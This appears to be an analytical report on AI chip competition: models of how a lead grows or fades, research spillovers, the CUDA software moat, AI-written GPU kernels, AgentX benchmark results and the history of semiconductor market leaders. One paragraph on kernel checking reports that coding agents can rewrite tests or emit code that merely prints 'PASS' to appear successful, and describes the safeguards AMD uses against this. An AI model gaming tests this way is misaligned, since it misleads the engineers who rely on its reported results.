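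Research can accelerate at two similar companies while the leader's lead shrinks. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at its rival. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates at both. But the rival also benefits from what the leader learns, so a lead of one improvement produces a further lead of only 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4), and the lead fades. It would grow only if the difference between the two numbers exceeded 1.

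### Two chip designers

The Jones equation also extends to two competing chip designers. What follows is an illustration of how a lead behaves, not an estimate for Nvidia or anyone else. Each company i has its own technology, research effort and AI:

growth rate of A_i = L_i^λ × A_i^(−β) × C_i^θ

Dividing the leader's growth rate by the rival's gives

leader's growth ÷ rival's growth = (L₁/L₂)^λ × (A₁/A₂)^(−β) × (C₁/C₂)^θ

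If both companies spend the same and use the same AI, only the middle term differs between them. The leader is further along, so its next advance is harder and it grows more slowly. With β at 0.2, a leader that is 1.5 times ahead grows about 8% more slowly than its rival (1.5^(−0.2) ≈ 0.92). Better AI speeds up both companies without changing the ratio of their growth rates, so the gap closes sooner.

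If AI is instead completely private, so that each company's AI depends only on its own technology and C_i = A_i^κ, the ratio becomes (A₁/A₂)^(θκ − β). The gap widens only if θκ is greater than β, which is also the condition for each company to accelerate by itself.

The table shows a company that starts 1.5 times ahead of a rival whose technology doubles every year.

| θκ − β | Leader's growth rate compared with rival's | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years |
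|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% faster | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0 | Equal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 8% slower | 1.2 | 1.1 |

At this pace, a lead of 1.5 equals about seven months. After ten years, it has grown to about 14 months in the top row and shrunk to less than two months in the bottom row. Even the self-reinforcing lead grows by only about half a month in the first year.

With β at 0.2, the leader in this example needs AI that makes its research at least 8% more productive than its rival's, which isn't a high bar. But for the lead to keep growing, the AI advantage has to grow with it. If the leader's AI always makes its research 20% more productive than its rival's, the lead settles at about 2.5 (1.2^5), where it persists but no longer reinforces itself.

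κ is probably small for a seller of merchant chips. Nvidia sells its best accelerators to the companies that train the leading AI models, and AMD can use many of those models too. Google, which designs chips and trains its own models on them, could have a higher κ, but only to the extent that it keeps its best models and chips for itself.

### How quickly chip research gets harder

The best-known evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. They measured research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers.

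Between 1971 and 2014, this effort rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. Each unit of research therefore achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of 6.8% a year. Dividing that fall, roughly 7%, by the 35% annual growth in chip density gives a β of 0.2. Effort across the industry rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted, which would put β between about 0.14 and 0.22.

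A β of 0.2 is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues find for the whole US economy. Each step of progress in chips made the next only slightly harder, and research productivity has fallen so much mainly because companies have taken so many steps. Being ahead is therefore only a mild handicap for a chip company.

The estimate assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same data would give a β of about 0.1, so the data determine only the ratio of β to λ. With this ratio, a leader that is 1.5 times ahead needs a research budget only about 8% larger than its rival's to keep its lead from shrinking. If its budget grew in proportion to its lead, the lead would widen rapidly even without AI.

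The leader's handicap looks larger when only Intel's research is counted. Bloom and colleagues find that Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, which implies a β of about 0.39, so the leader would need a budget about 17% larger. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and presumably built on other companies' discoveries, so counting only its own research makes the later decline in research productivity look too steep.

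Moore's law also depends heavily on manufacturing research, which TSMC and its suppliers now do for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so the β for accelerator architecture may be quite different. Still, if β is near 0.2, a somewhat larger budget should have let chip leaders pull away from their rivals decades ago, and that mostly didn't happen. Something else must have held the leaders back, probably that rivals learned from them.

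### What chipmakers learn from each other

A spillover is knowledge gained by one company that helps its rivals. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured spillovers among 32 companies that made memory chips between 1974 and 1992. A new memory chip's yield starts low and rises as companies gain experience. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled.

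A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so a typical company learned most of what it knew from others' production. Companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

Suppose a leader has made 60 million chips, its main rival 20 million, and everyone else 20 million. If a company gets 1 unit of experience from each chip it makes and 0.3 units from each chip that others make, the leader has 72 million units and the rival 44 million. The leader has made three times as many chips but has only 1.6 times the experience. With a 20% learning rate, its costs are about 15% lower than the rival's. They would be about 30% lower if companies gained no experience from each other's chips.

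Experience with one generation of memory chip helped with the next in only two of the seven cases tested. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K chip without having made the previous generation, while five others left. Each new generation therefore erases part of a production lead, which limits how long the lead can last.

Contrary to that last result, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over between generations much more widely in another type of memory chip. He agreed that spillovers were significant and that companies still learned mostly from their own production. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for companies that make several products at once. Irwin and Klenow also had to infer costs from prices and market shares, because the companies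 didn't publish them. For these reasons, the exact size of spillovers is less certain than their existence.

More recent data cover foundries, which matter more for accelerators. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2004 to 2019 and found a learning rate of about 22%, with strong spillovers between countries. The estimated rate was much lower when the analysis ignored foreign spillovers. Foundries also applied what they learned from one manufacturing technology to another.

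#### How knowledge gets out

Engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Richard Ho brought years of experience with Google's chips to OpenAI, and AlphaChip's creators left Google to start Ricursive Intelligence. Goldberg and colleagues list hiring engineers from abroad among the likely ways knowledge spreads, along with licensing, foreign investment and joint research.

Rivals can also take a finished chip apart. Specialist firms remove its layers one at a time and photograph the circuits. AMD entered the processor market in the mid-1970s with a copy of Intel's 8080 that AMD engineers had worked out from photographs. US law has forbidden copying a chip's layout since 1984, but competitors may still study the layout and use what they learn in an original design. A rival can learn how Nvidia divided up the B200 and how much area it gave to each part, even though nobody will trace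 every wire.

Shared suppliers are probably the most important channel through which knowledge about AI chips spreads between competitors. When Nvidia pays TSMC to produce a very large chip on a new process, TSMC's engineers learn how to raise the yield, and AMD and Google benefit when they use the same process. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge also spreads between foundries, because fabless companies work with several of them and carry what they learn from one to another. Design-software companies spread knowledge too when they turn the solution to one customer's difficult problem into a feature for all customers.

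Some knowledge stays where it was developed. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that higher yields come more from deliberate effort than from production volume, and that companies lose some of what they learned when they move a process to another factory. Goldberg and colleagues stress that spillovers often depend on deliberate cooperation, so companies can also limit them by sharing less.

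#### How much spillover cancels a growing lead

In the top row of the table, where the lead reinforces itself, the lead grew by about half a month in the first year. If learning from the leader saves the rival more than half a month of work a year, the lead shrinks instead. One well-chosen hire could save the rival that much. When the lead is larger, more knowledge has to reach the rival to cancel the lead's growth, but the rival also has more to learn.

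AI may change how much of a company's knowledge reaches its rivals. If AI agents do most of the design work, that knowledge is held in the company's private models and records, and fewer engineers can take it to a competitor, which would strengthen the leader. But AI could also help rivals analyse photographs of a chip, read thousands of papers and patents, and reconstruct how a design works. AI developers that serve several chip companies may become a new shared supplier. OpenAI, for instance, has worked on its own chip and on AMD's, and its engineers learn from both which methods work.

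The balance probably depends on who has access to the best design models. If chip companies rent them from a few AI developers, spillovers should stay high, whereas private models trained on private records would make the industry more like Burtsev's closed laboratories.

### What the two-company model leaves out

The model assumes the rival does its own research. But a rival may instead copy each of the leader's chips a year later, in which case the lead stays at one year whatever the exponents are.

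Delays also limit how fast a lead can build up. In Burtsev's model, extra research effort can't make improvements compound faster than the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of the development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the limit is about 36% a year for software with a six-month cycle but only 9% for chips with a two-year cycle.

Adding AI researchers may not speed up progress much, because some research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for AI research in general. A lower λ in the model represents this constraint. If λ is 0.3, a company that runs ten times as many AI agents as its rival advances only about twice as fast (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

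The exponents can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is good at improving one part of a system but not the rest. Suppose a chip spends half its running time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory, and AI can speed up only the arithmetic. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the chip's speed. The leader would approach that limit first and slow down while its rivals were still making the easy gains. Its lead could therefore look self-reinforcing for a few generations and then shrink.

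Describing each company's technology with a single number, A, leaves out which architecture the company is developing. The leader in GPUs has the highest A for GPUs, but a company working on a very different architecture is at an earlier stage, when improvements are still easy. It will be behind at first, and most such attempts fail, but one that succeeds can improve faster than the leader without better AI or a bigger budget.

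## Whether AI-written code removes the software barrier

A rival that matches Nvidia's hardware still needs software that makes its chip fast. Emilio Andere, who runs the start-up Wafer, argues in WIRED's *AI Could Democratize One of Tech's Most Valuable Resources* that the best chips from AMD, Amazon and Google already equal Nvidia's in theoretical arithmetic speed. Many buyers stay with Nvidia anyway because of CUDA, its software platform. AI can now write much of the code that rivals lack, though it has made more progress with single kernels than with the large systems that serve models to users.

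### Why CUDA keeps buyers

A developer who runs a new model on Nvidia's GPUs can usually find a tuned kernel for every operation, libraries that pick the fastest kernel for each input size, and debugging tools that show where a program wastes time. Most engineers who know how to tune kernels learned on Nvidia's chips. These engineers are expensive and in high demand, according to Andere.

Moving to another chip means replacing a lot of this software. Andere says Anthropic had to rewrite its model's code from scratch to run it efficiently on Amazon's Trainium. The work also continues after the switch, because new models need new kernels. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* notes that new techniques often launch with a kernel tuned only for Nvidia's latest hardware.

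A delay in switching accelerators can cost a company more than the engineers who do the work. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on accelerators and could save 20% by switching, but ten engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, would need six months to move its models. The engineers would cost $2.5 million, while the company would miss $100 million in savings during those six months. A company that spends $10 million a year on accelerators would save $2 million in the first year, which is less than the same engineers would cost. AI-written code could help the large company switch sooner and reduce what the small one spends on engineers.

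Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the barrier was never really CUDA itself, and his example is a case of the hardware lottery. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that TPUs struggle to run DeepSeek's model because the Chinese developer shaped parts of it to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips.

Nvidia's older Hopper chips also show that CUDA alone doesn't make a chip fast. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Hopper struggles with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, partly because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and partly because nobody has tuned the kernels it needs. Nvidia's newer chips run the model much better because engineers have done that tuning for them.

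### How correct code can run slowly

Each time a language model produces a token, its attention kernel reads the KV cache, the stored results for the conversation so far. To use the whole chip for a single user, the kernel has to split the cache among different parts of the chip and combine their outputs.

AMD's MI355X accelerator has 256 compute units. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that AMD's serving software always split the cache into 16 pieces for one kernel, leaving the other 240 units idle. In a conversation of 160,000 tokens, each busy unit read 10,000 tokens' worth of cache, when 256 units could have read 625 each. Using all the units wouldn't make the step 16 times faster, because they share the same memory and combining the results takes time. The slow version still gives the right answer, so a test that checks only the output would miss the problem.

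A small software correction can make a chip serve models much faster. In March 2026 engineers changed how vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, selected an attention kernel on AMD's MI355X. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, that change alone raised the speed for each user from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens a second.

### The case that AI can write the missing code

Wafer uses reinforcement learning to train open-source models to write kernels. Kernels suit this method because a computer can check each attempt's output and measure its speed. Wafer also builds tools that help Claude and GPT write kernels, and works with AMD and Amazon on software for their chips. It raised $40 million in September 2026 from investors including AMD's venture arm, according to Sacra.

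Wafer now runs models for customers as well. Wing, one of its investors, argues in *Investing in Wafer* that the cheapest chip varies by model and that finding it is increasingly a software problem. If Wafer can move each model to the cheapest chip, its customers won't need to know whether they are using Nvidia or AMD.

Anthropic has reported the largest saving. It says its Claude Mythos Preview model cut the time needed to get a model onto the MI355X from up to 12 months to about three days, and wrote almost all the kernels by itself (Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). In the earlier example, a three-day delay would cost the large company less than $2 million in lost savings instead of $100 million. But the three days covered only prompt processing for one model, and a working service also has to generate answers and manage many users at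 once.

*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware. Anthropic plans to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips. OpenAI's Codex helped get three outside models running on Jalapeño within two months.

#### What the kernel benchmarks measure

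KernelBench, published in February 2025, tests whether AI can write kernels that are correct and faster than PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI programming. On its middle level, which combines several operations, the best model succeeded on 36% of tasks on the first attempt and 72% after ten rounds of revision, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that the best systems now succeed on 95 to 100% of these tasks.

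PyTorch is fairly easy to beat, however, because its basic mode runs operations one at a time, even when many could be combined. The system that *LLM4LLM* introduces was at least twice as fast as PyTorch on only about 40% of the tasks.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing AI-written kernels for 30 operations from real production systems with the fastest speed the hardware allows. Six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of that limit. They could write the code but lacked the specialised knowledge to make it fast. The researchers then built an agent that measures its own attempts and can consult expert notes and reference kernels. In a case study, its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned ones. It wrote them in FlyDSL, a kernel language from AMD, so the result is relevant to Nvidia's rivals.

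Expert advice also helped in *D2K-Bench* (2026), which tested five models on Nvidia's B200. Guidance on the design raised the share of correct kernels from 93.1% to 98.5% and the performance score by about a third. Agents can reuse expert knowledge once somebody has written it down, so public kernels and documentation help a company that is catching up. AMD has an advantage here because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source.

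AI-written kernels also need checking. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, has a setting that undoes any changes the agent makes to the tests, because agents could otherwise rewrite them to pass. Another AMD tool looks for code that just prints "PASS". With such checks in place, GEAK has made a complete serving system about 22% faster by rewriting one group of operations, but its gains on another group stalled at around 10%.

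### What AgentX found

SemiAnalysis released AgentX in August 2026 to test how well chips serve coding agents. At every step, an agent resends the whole history of its task to the model. A good serving system caches the results for the old part and processes only what is new.

AgentX replays 393 real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the text with synthetic tokens but kept the timing, the length of each request and the pattern of repeated text. AgentX measures response speed and cost in hour-long runs, varying the number of simultaneous sessions. The full set of tests uses more than 1,000 chips.

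The August results compared AMD's MI355X with several Nvidia systems. Most ran the open-source serving programs vLLM or SGLang, but AMD also entered its own engine, ATOM.

| Model | Where Nvidia led | Where AMD led or drew level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens a second per user, both on SGLang | Cheaper than the GB300 on part of the range, using ATOM |
| Kimi K3 | Long sessions in the first week, when vLLM was unusable on AMD's chip | Cheaper than the GB300 on vLLM for responses of 40 to 60 seconds, using ATOM |
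| DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 on vLLM and B200 on SGLang | Level with the B200 on vLLM until 21 August |
| Qwen3.5 | Over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user, both on SGLang | No lead reported |
| MiniMax M3 | Far ahead overall | No lead reported |

The largest gaps occur at high response speeds, where each system serves very few users and small differences in software turn into large ratios.

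SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that AMD couldn't have closed the fivefold gap in cost per token on that model even by giving its chips away. If a token costs $1 on Nvidia's system and $5 on AMD's, and chips account for 70% of AMD's cost, a token would still cost $1.50 in power, buildings and other expenses with free chips. Giving the chips away would close the gap only if they accounted for at least 80% of AMD's cost.

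AMD's results with ATOM show that its hardware can do much better, but few customers benefit. Quilici and colleagues report that most AI developers don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. AMD would help more customers by moving ATOM's improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

### Nvidia's software improves too

AMD's software has improved fast. AMD (2026) reports that the MI355X became more than 100 times faster on DeepSeek V4 in less than a month, although a gain that large also means performance was very poor to begin with. By August, AMD's SGLang team had matched the cost performance of Nvidia's B200 on vLLM.

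On 21 August the B200 pulled ahead again. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* attributes the change to work on vLLM by Nvidia and Inferact, a company that helps develop vLLM. The B200 was already ahead when it ran SGLang instead, so AMD had caught up with only one of Nvidia's two main open-source options. AMD describes a similar race in a simpler June test on MiniMax M3: "AMD took the lead early, and NVIDIA caught up fast."

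Nvidia is also getting more out of its existing chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software improvements made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. AMD won the DeepSeek R1 test, but it used a cluster of 512 chips, while Nvidia's systems had 288.

AI can also speed up Nvidia's mature software. The start-up Standard Kernel says its AI-written kernels run 1.8 to 4 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN library on the H100, according to Silicon Wire's *Standard Kernel Raises $20M*. If that holds for ordinary workloads, even one of the industry's most heavily tuned libraries has a lot of room to improve.

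Amazon has since done better than AMD did in August. Its first AgentX results, submitted on 25 November, showed Trainium3 delivering up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 and B300 (Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). These results are previews and don't include Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. Nvidia says Vera Rubin processes up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on one AgentX test, but that figure is for a high response speed and SemiAnalysis hasn't yet reviewed it. Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in MLPerf, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

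### From single kernels to whole serving systems

An AI agent can usually test a kernel on one chip in minutes, but a serving system may need dozens of chips and several programs to work together. The serving system assigns requests to machines, controls what stays in the cache and moves data between the chips that process prompts and those that generate answers. Large models also spread their experts, the specialised parts that each process some of the tokens, across many chips.

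ATOM had this kind of problem. On one AgentX test, it found stored results for most of the repeated text but discarded them because a small related piece was missing. After AMD's engineers fixed this, the share of input that came from the cache rose from 5.6% to 96.45%. For a request of 142,000 tokens, that would cut the number the chip has to process again from about 134,000 to 5,000, a saving that a faster attention kernel could not have matched.

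Techniques that work separately can also fail when combined. Before March 2026, DeepSeek R1 could run on AMD's software with separate chips for processing prompts and generating answers, and it scored over 95% on a mathematics test. When engineers also divided the attention computation for users' requests among the chips, the score fell to almost zero. They have since fixed the fault, but Shan and colleagues say that AMD still can't count on such combinations working with every model.

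AMD is catching up here too, though it started late. Since early 2024, Nvidia users have had open-source software that processes prompts and generates answers on separate chips and spreads a model's experts across many chips. AMD's first public version appeared in January 2026. AMD had a system with separate chips ready the day MiniMax M3 was released. By July, its ordinary serving speed matched that of Nvidia's B200 on single exchanges, but in August Nvidia was far ahead on AgentX's long sessions. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding engineers only for speed on short tasks.

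Google has found the same split between simple and complex serving. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested Google's seventh-generation TPU on Qwen3.5 with new software for outside customers. At 100 tokens a second per user, the TPU cost about 19% less per token than the B200. But at medium response times, GB300 racks with separate chips for prompts and answers were about 30% better value than the TPU. Google has run its own services with separate chips for years but hasn't yet put all of that knowledge into the software it offers others. Tuning the TPU for this one model took hundreds of engineering hours, a small expense for Google.

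AI agents can also help with whole systems. SemiAnalysis has used Claude Code and Codex to find and fix bugs in the software that serves AI models, including one that stopped AMD chips processing prompts from exchanging data with those generating answers. Its team of two or three engineers says it couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier. People still guided the agents, and the fixes needed testing on real machines.

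### Whether AI helps the follower more

AI-written code can help a follower with poor software more than it helps the leader, because the follower has more room to improve. Suppose two chips are equally powerful, but the leader's software reaches 50% of the maximum possible speed and the follower's only 10%, so the leader is five times as fast. If both companies use the same AI equally well and each closes half of its remaining distance to the limit, the leader reaches 75% and the follower 55%. The leader is then only about 1.4 times as fast.

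New models keep reopening the gap, so the time it takes to catch up matters as much as the final result. AMD took 14 weeks after GLM-5 launched to offer lower costs than Nvidia on most single-server tests, according to SemiAnalysis. If customers use a model for 26 weeks, a 14-week delay leaves AMD behind for just over half that time. If AI cuts the delay to 3 weeks, AMD is behind for 12% of it. But AI may also lead developers to replace models sooner. With a new model every 13 weeks, the same 3-week delay would take up 23% of each model's life.

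New chips create a similar delay. AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many kernels. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to Blackwell, which lets Nvidia reuse more of its work.

A shortage of test machines could prevent AMD from making full use of AI coding agents. Each agent needs GPUs to test its code, and one engineer may run dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues report that AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia sets aside for its software developers. Even 8,000 additional GPUs due in 2026 wouldn't be enough. AMD could keep more of its own chips for testing, but it would then have fewer to sell.

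SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but in July 2026 it said AMD had a great chance of success if it solved the shortage of test machines and its problems with producing complete racks. Later results from AgentX showed that AMD was still far behind on several models, but they also gave its engineers a clear list of faults to fix.

The software barrier will probably fall first for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong coding models, their own serving software and enough machines to test it. Smaller companies mostly depend on vLLM and SGLang, so they benefit when someone shares an improvement to either. If the large developers keep their best kernels private, they could switch freely between chips while smaller companies remain tied to Nvidia.

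## How long semiconductor leaders have stayed ahead

Nvidia has led in AI chips for 10 to 14 years, depending on when one starts counting. Earlier leads in the chip industry lasted from about three years to more than forty. The table covers memory, PC processors, lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light), foundries and graphics chips. Most dates and market shares are approximate.

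| Leader | Product | Years in the lead | Peak share | What ended or sustains the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Memory chips | 4, to the mid-1970s | Over 80% | American rivals, then Japanese ones |
| Japanese companies together | Memory chips | 18, to 1998 | Over 70% | Korean investment and lower costs |
| Samsung | Memory chips | 32, to 2025 | At least 45% | SK Hynix's success with HBM |
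| Intel | PC processors | 45, continuing | Over 80% | Software written for its chips |
| Kulicke and Soffa | Lithography machines | 9, to 1974 | Nearly 100% | Rivals with similar machines |
| Perkin-Elmer | Lithography machines | 6, to the early 1980s | 78% of scanners | A new type of machine |
| GCA | Lithography machines | 3, to the mid-1980s | 55% of early steppers | A better version of its own machine |
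| Nikon | Lithography machines | 17, to about 2002 | 70% of later steppers | Several new designs from ASML |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 24, continuing | Over 80% | Extreme-ultraviolet machines that nobody else makes |
| TSMC | Foundry services | 39, continuing | About 70% | Manufacturing skill and many customers |
| 3dfx | 3D graphics chips | 3, to 1999 | About 80% | Nvidia's faster releases |

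Eight of these leads have ended, and five of them lasted less than ten years. The three that continue have each lasted at least 24 years.

### Why the choice of cases matters

All five fields are part of the AI chip supply chain or closely related to it, and all are well documented. But people tend to write about an industry because something dramatic happened there. The best-known study of chip leaders losing their position is Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's work on lithography, an industry they chose partly because it offered several examples. Someone who knew only their cases would think that the leader loses its position whenever a new kind of machine arrives.

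Looking at today's leaders produces the opposite error, overestimating how long leads last, because a long lead is more likely to be under way in any given year. Suppose a field has ten leaders in a row that last three years each and one that lasts 30. The average lead is about 5.5 years. But someone who looks at the field in a random year has a 50% chance of finding the 30-year leader, so the average lead they would find is 16.5 years. This is partly why TSMC and ASML are famous now.

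How long a leader stayed ahead also depends on how the field and the leader are defined. Intel still leads in PC processors, but it would have lost its lead years ago if phones counted as computers. Japanese memory makers led for 18 years as a group, but the top company among them kept changing.

### Memory chips

Intel began in 1968 as a memory company. Its first great success was dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type of chip used as a computer's main working memory. In 1974 Intel had more than 80% of the DRAM market, but Texas Instruments and Mostek soon overtook it with chips that held more data. A new generation of DRAM arrived every three or four years, usually with a new leader. Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba each led for a time in the 1980s.

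Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, dates the change from American to Japanese leadership to about 1980. In 1985 American manufacturers filed a series of lawsuits accusing Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Intel left the DRAM market that year with a share of a few per cent. Its managers had long given factory space to whichever product earned the most per wafer, which was increasingly the microprocessor. As a result, Intel had almost stopped making DRAM before its executives decided to leave.

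Samsung became the largest memory company in 1993. South Korea passed Japan in 1999 according to Shin, or in 1998 according to the museum's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. *Samsung Takes Record Share of Global DRAM in Q3* (Howard, 2011) put Samsung's share of DRAM revenue at 45%, its highest until then.

In steel, latecomers overtook leaders that were stuck with old plants. Shin points out that this doesn't work in memory, where every company has to replace its equipment for each generation. Japanese and Korean companies caught up by compressing the stages of development, and eventually by working on two generations at once. Shin thinks mass production mattered even more than development. The winners invested heavily, raised output fast and kept improving the manufacturing process, and Samsung then used the same skills to stay ahead.

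In the 2000s, Toshiba developed new generations of flash memory, which keeps its data without power, faster than Samsung. But Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and became the market leader. An AI system that shortened only the design stage would have helped Toshiba with development, where it was already ahead, but not with mass production.

Samsung led the DRAM market for more than three decades, until SK Hynix overtook it in 2025. Samsung's share fell by 8.8 percentage points in six months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Thanks, Nvidia* (2025) attributes the change to demand for AI memory and an exclusive supply deal with Nvidia. Samsung lost its lead when the most profitable buyers wanted HBM, a different product from the ordinary DRAM in which it had led.

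### Microprocessors

Intel created the first microprocessor in 1971, and its lead in PCs dates from 1981, when IBM chose an Intel chip for its personal computer. Programs written for that PC needed a compatible processor, so each new program made it harder for buyers to switch to an incompatible one. IBM wanted a second supplier, so Intel licensed its design to AMD. The licence led to years of lawsuits, but it gave AMD a way into the market that most of Intel's rivals lacked.

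Shin (2015) found no noticeable change of leadership in microprocessors in more than four decades. He contrasts this with memory, which needs the most capital and the least design work of the chip industry's main segments. This contrast is only weak evidence that leads based on design last longer than leads based on manufacturing, a pattern that would favor Nvidia. TSMC and Samsung are strong counterexamples, and Intel's lead rested on manufacturing as well as design.

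Phones were Intel's largest missed opportunity. It declined to make the processor for Apple's first iPhone because Apple offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost, and in 2006 it sold its low-power mobile processor business. By the time it returned with a phone version of its PC chips, phone makers had built their software around designs from the British company Arm. Intel's mobile division lost $4.2 billion in 2014, and in 2016 the company cancelled its main phone chips. Intel hadn't fallen behind in PC processors during this time, but growth had moved to buyers who cared more about battery life and price.

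Intel lost ground in its own market because of delays at its factories. It had planned to start volume production on its 10-nanometre process in about 2016, but didn't reach it until 2019. AMD had spun off its factories in 2009, and in 2019 it moved its best processors to TSMC, whose newest process was by then at least as good as Intel's. AMD's share of server processors rose from under 1% in 2017 to more than a quarter by 2025. AMD also had a strong new design, but it would probably have gained much less share if Intel's factories had stayed on schedule.

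### What AMD's competition did to Intel

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examines whether having a rival made Intel improve its processors faster, using a model of the PC processor market fitted to data from 1993 to 2004. Intel and AMD together sold 95% of PC processors at the time, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters.

In the model, each company chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either improves the company's processor by one step of about 20% or fails and leaves it unchanged. Spending more raises the chance of success. A company that is behind gets more from each research dollar because it can learn from the leader. Buyers compare the new chips with the one they already own and decide whether to upgrade or wait.

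Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters so that its prices, market shares and rates of improvement matched the real averages. Then they removed AMD and ran the model again:

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of improvement per quarter | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Prices | Baseline | 50% higher |
| Buyers' gains per year | Baseline | $12 billion lower |

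Without AMD, the best processors would have improved 4.2% faster. Processors don't wear out, and about 82% of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine, so even a monopolist would have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. It could also have charged much more for each improvement, which would have made research more profitable. But research spending would have doubled for a gain of only 4.2%, and buyers would still have lost overall because of the higher prices.

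The result depends heavily on replacement sales. When first-time buyers entered Goettler and Gordon's simulated market fast enough, the two competing companies innovated more than a monopolist. AI chips are currently closer to that case. Sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, so most buyers are adding capacity, and Nvidia has less need to make its old chips obsolete to sell new ones. Competition from AMD and Google is therefore more likely to speed up progress in AI chips than competition from AMD was in PCs.

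They also varied how much the follower could learn from the leader, which bears on private AI design tools. With the amount of learning they estimated for Intel and AMD, two equally capable companies spent most of their time level or one step apart, and alternated in the lead. With no learning, the companies competed hard until one fell about seven steps behind. Its processor was then roughly a quarter as good as the leader's, and it gave up on research. The leader cut its research too, because it no longer faced a serious rival. Innovation was highest when the follower could learn 30 to 40% as much as in the estimated case.

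If AI design tools stopped knowledge from leaking to rivals, this model would predict a short, intense race, followed by a lasting lead and slower progress. But the model reduces each company's technology to a single number and leaves out setbacks such as a three-year factory delay and new kinds of product such as the smartphone. Its data also end before Intel's worst problems.

### Lithography

A lithography machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, followed every project to develop such a machine from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found four changes in the type of machine, and each time a new company took the lead:

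| New type of machine | What changed | Company with the largest share | Its share of sales of that type, to 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | The mask no longer touches the wafer | Canon | 67% |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the pattern onto one part of the wafer at a time | GCA | 55% |
| Second stepper | A larger lens, with alignment at each position | Nikon | 70% |

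The established companies saw most of these changes coming and usually invested heavily in them. They also understood the parts, which stayed much the same, but the way the parts had to work together changed. Henderson and Clark call this architectural innovation and argue that it is especially dangerous because a company's habits and departments come to mirror its existing product.

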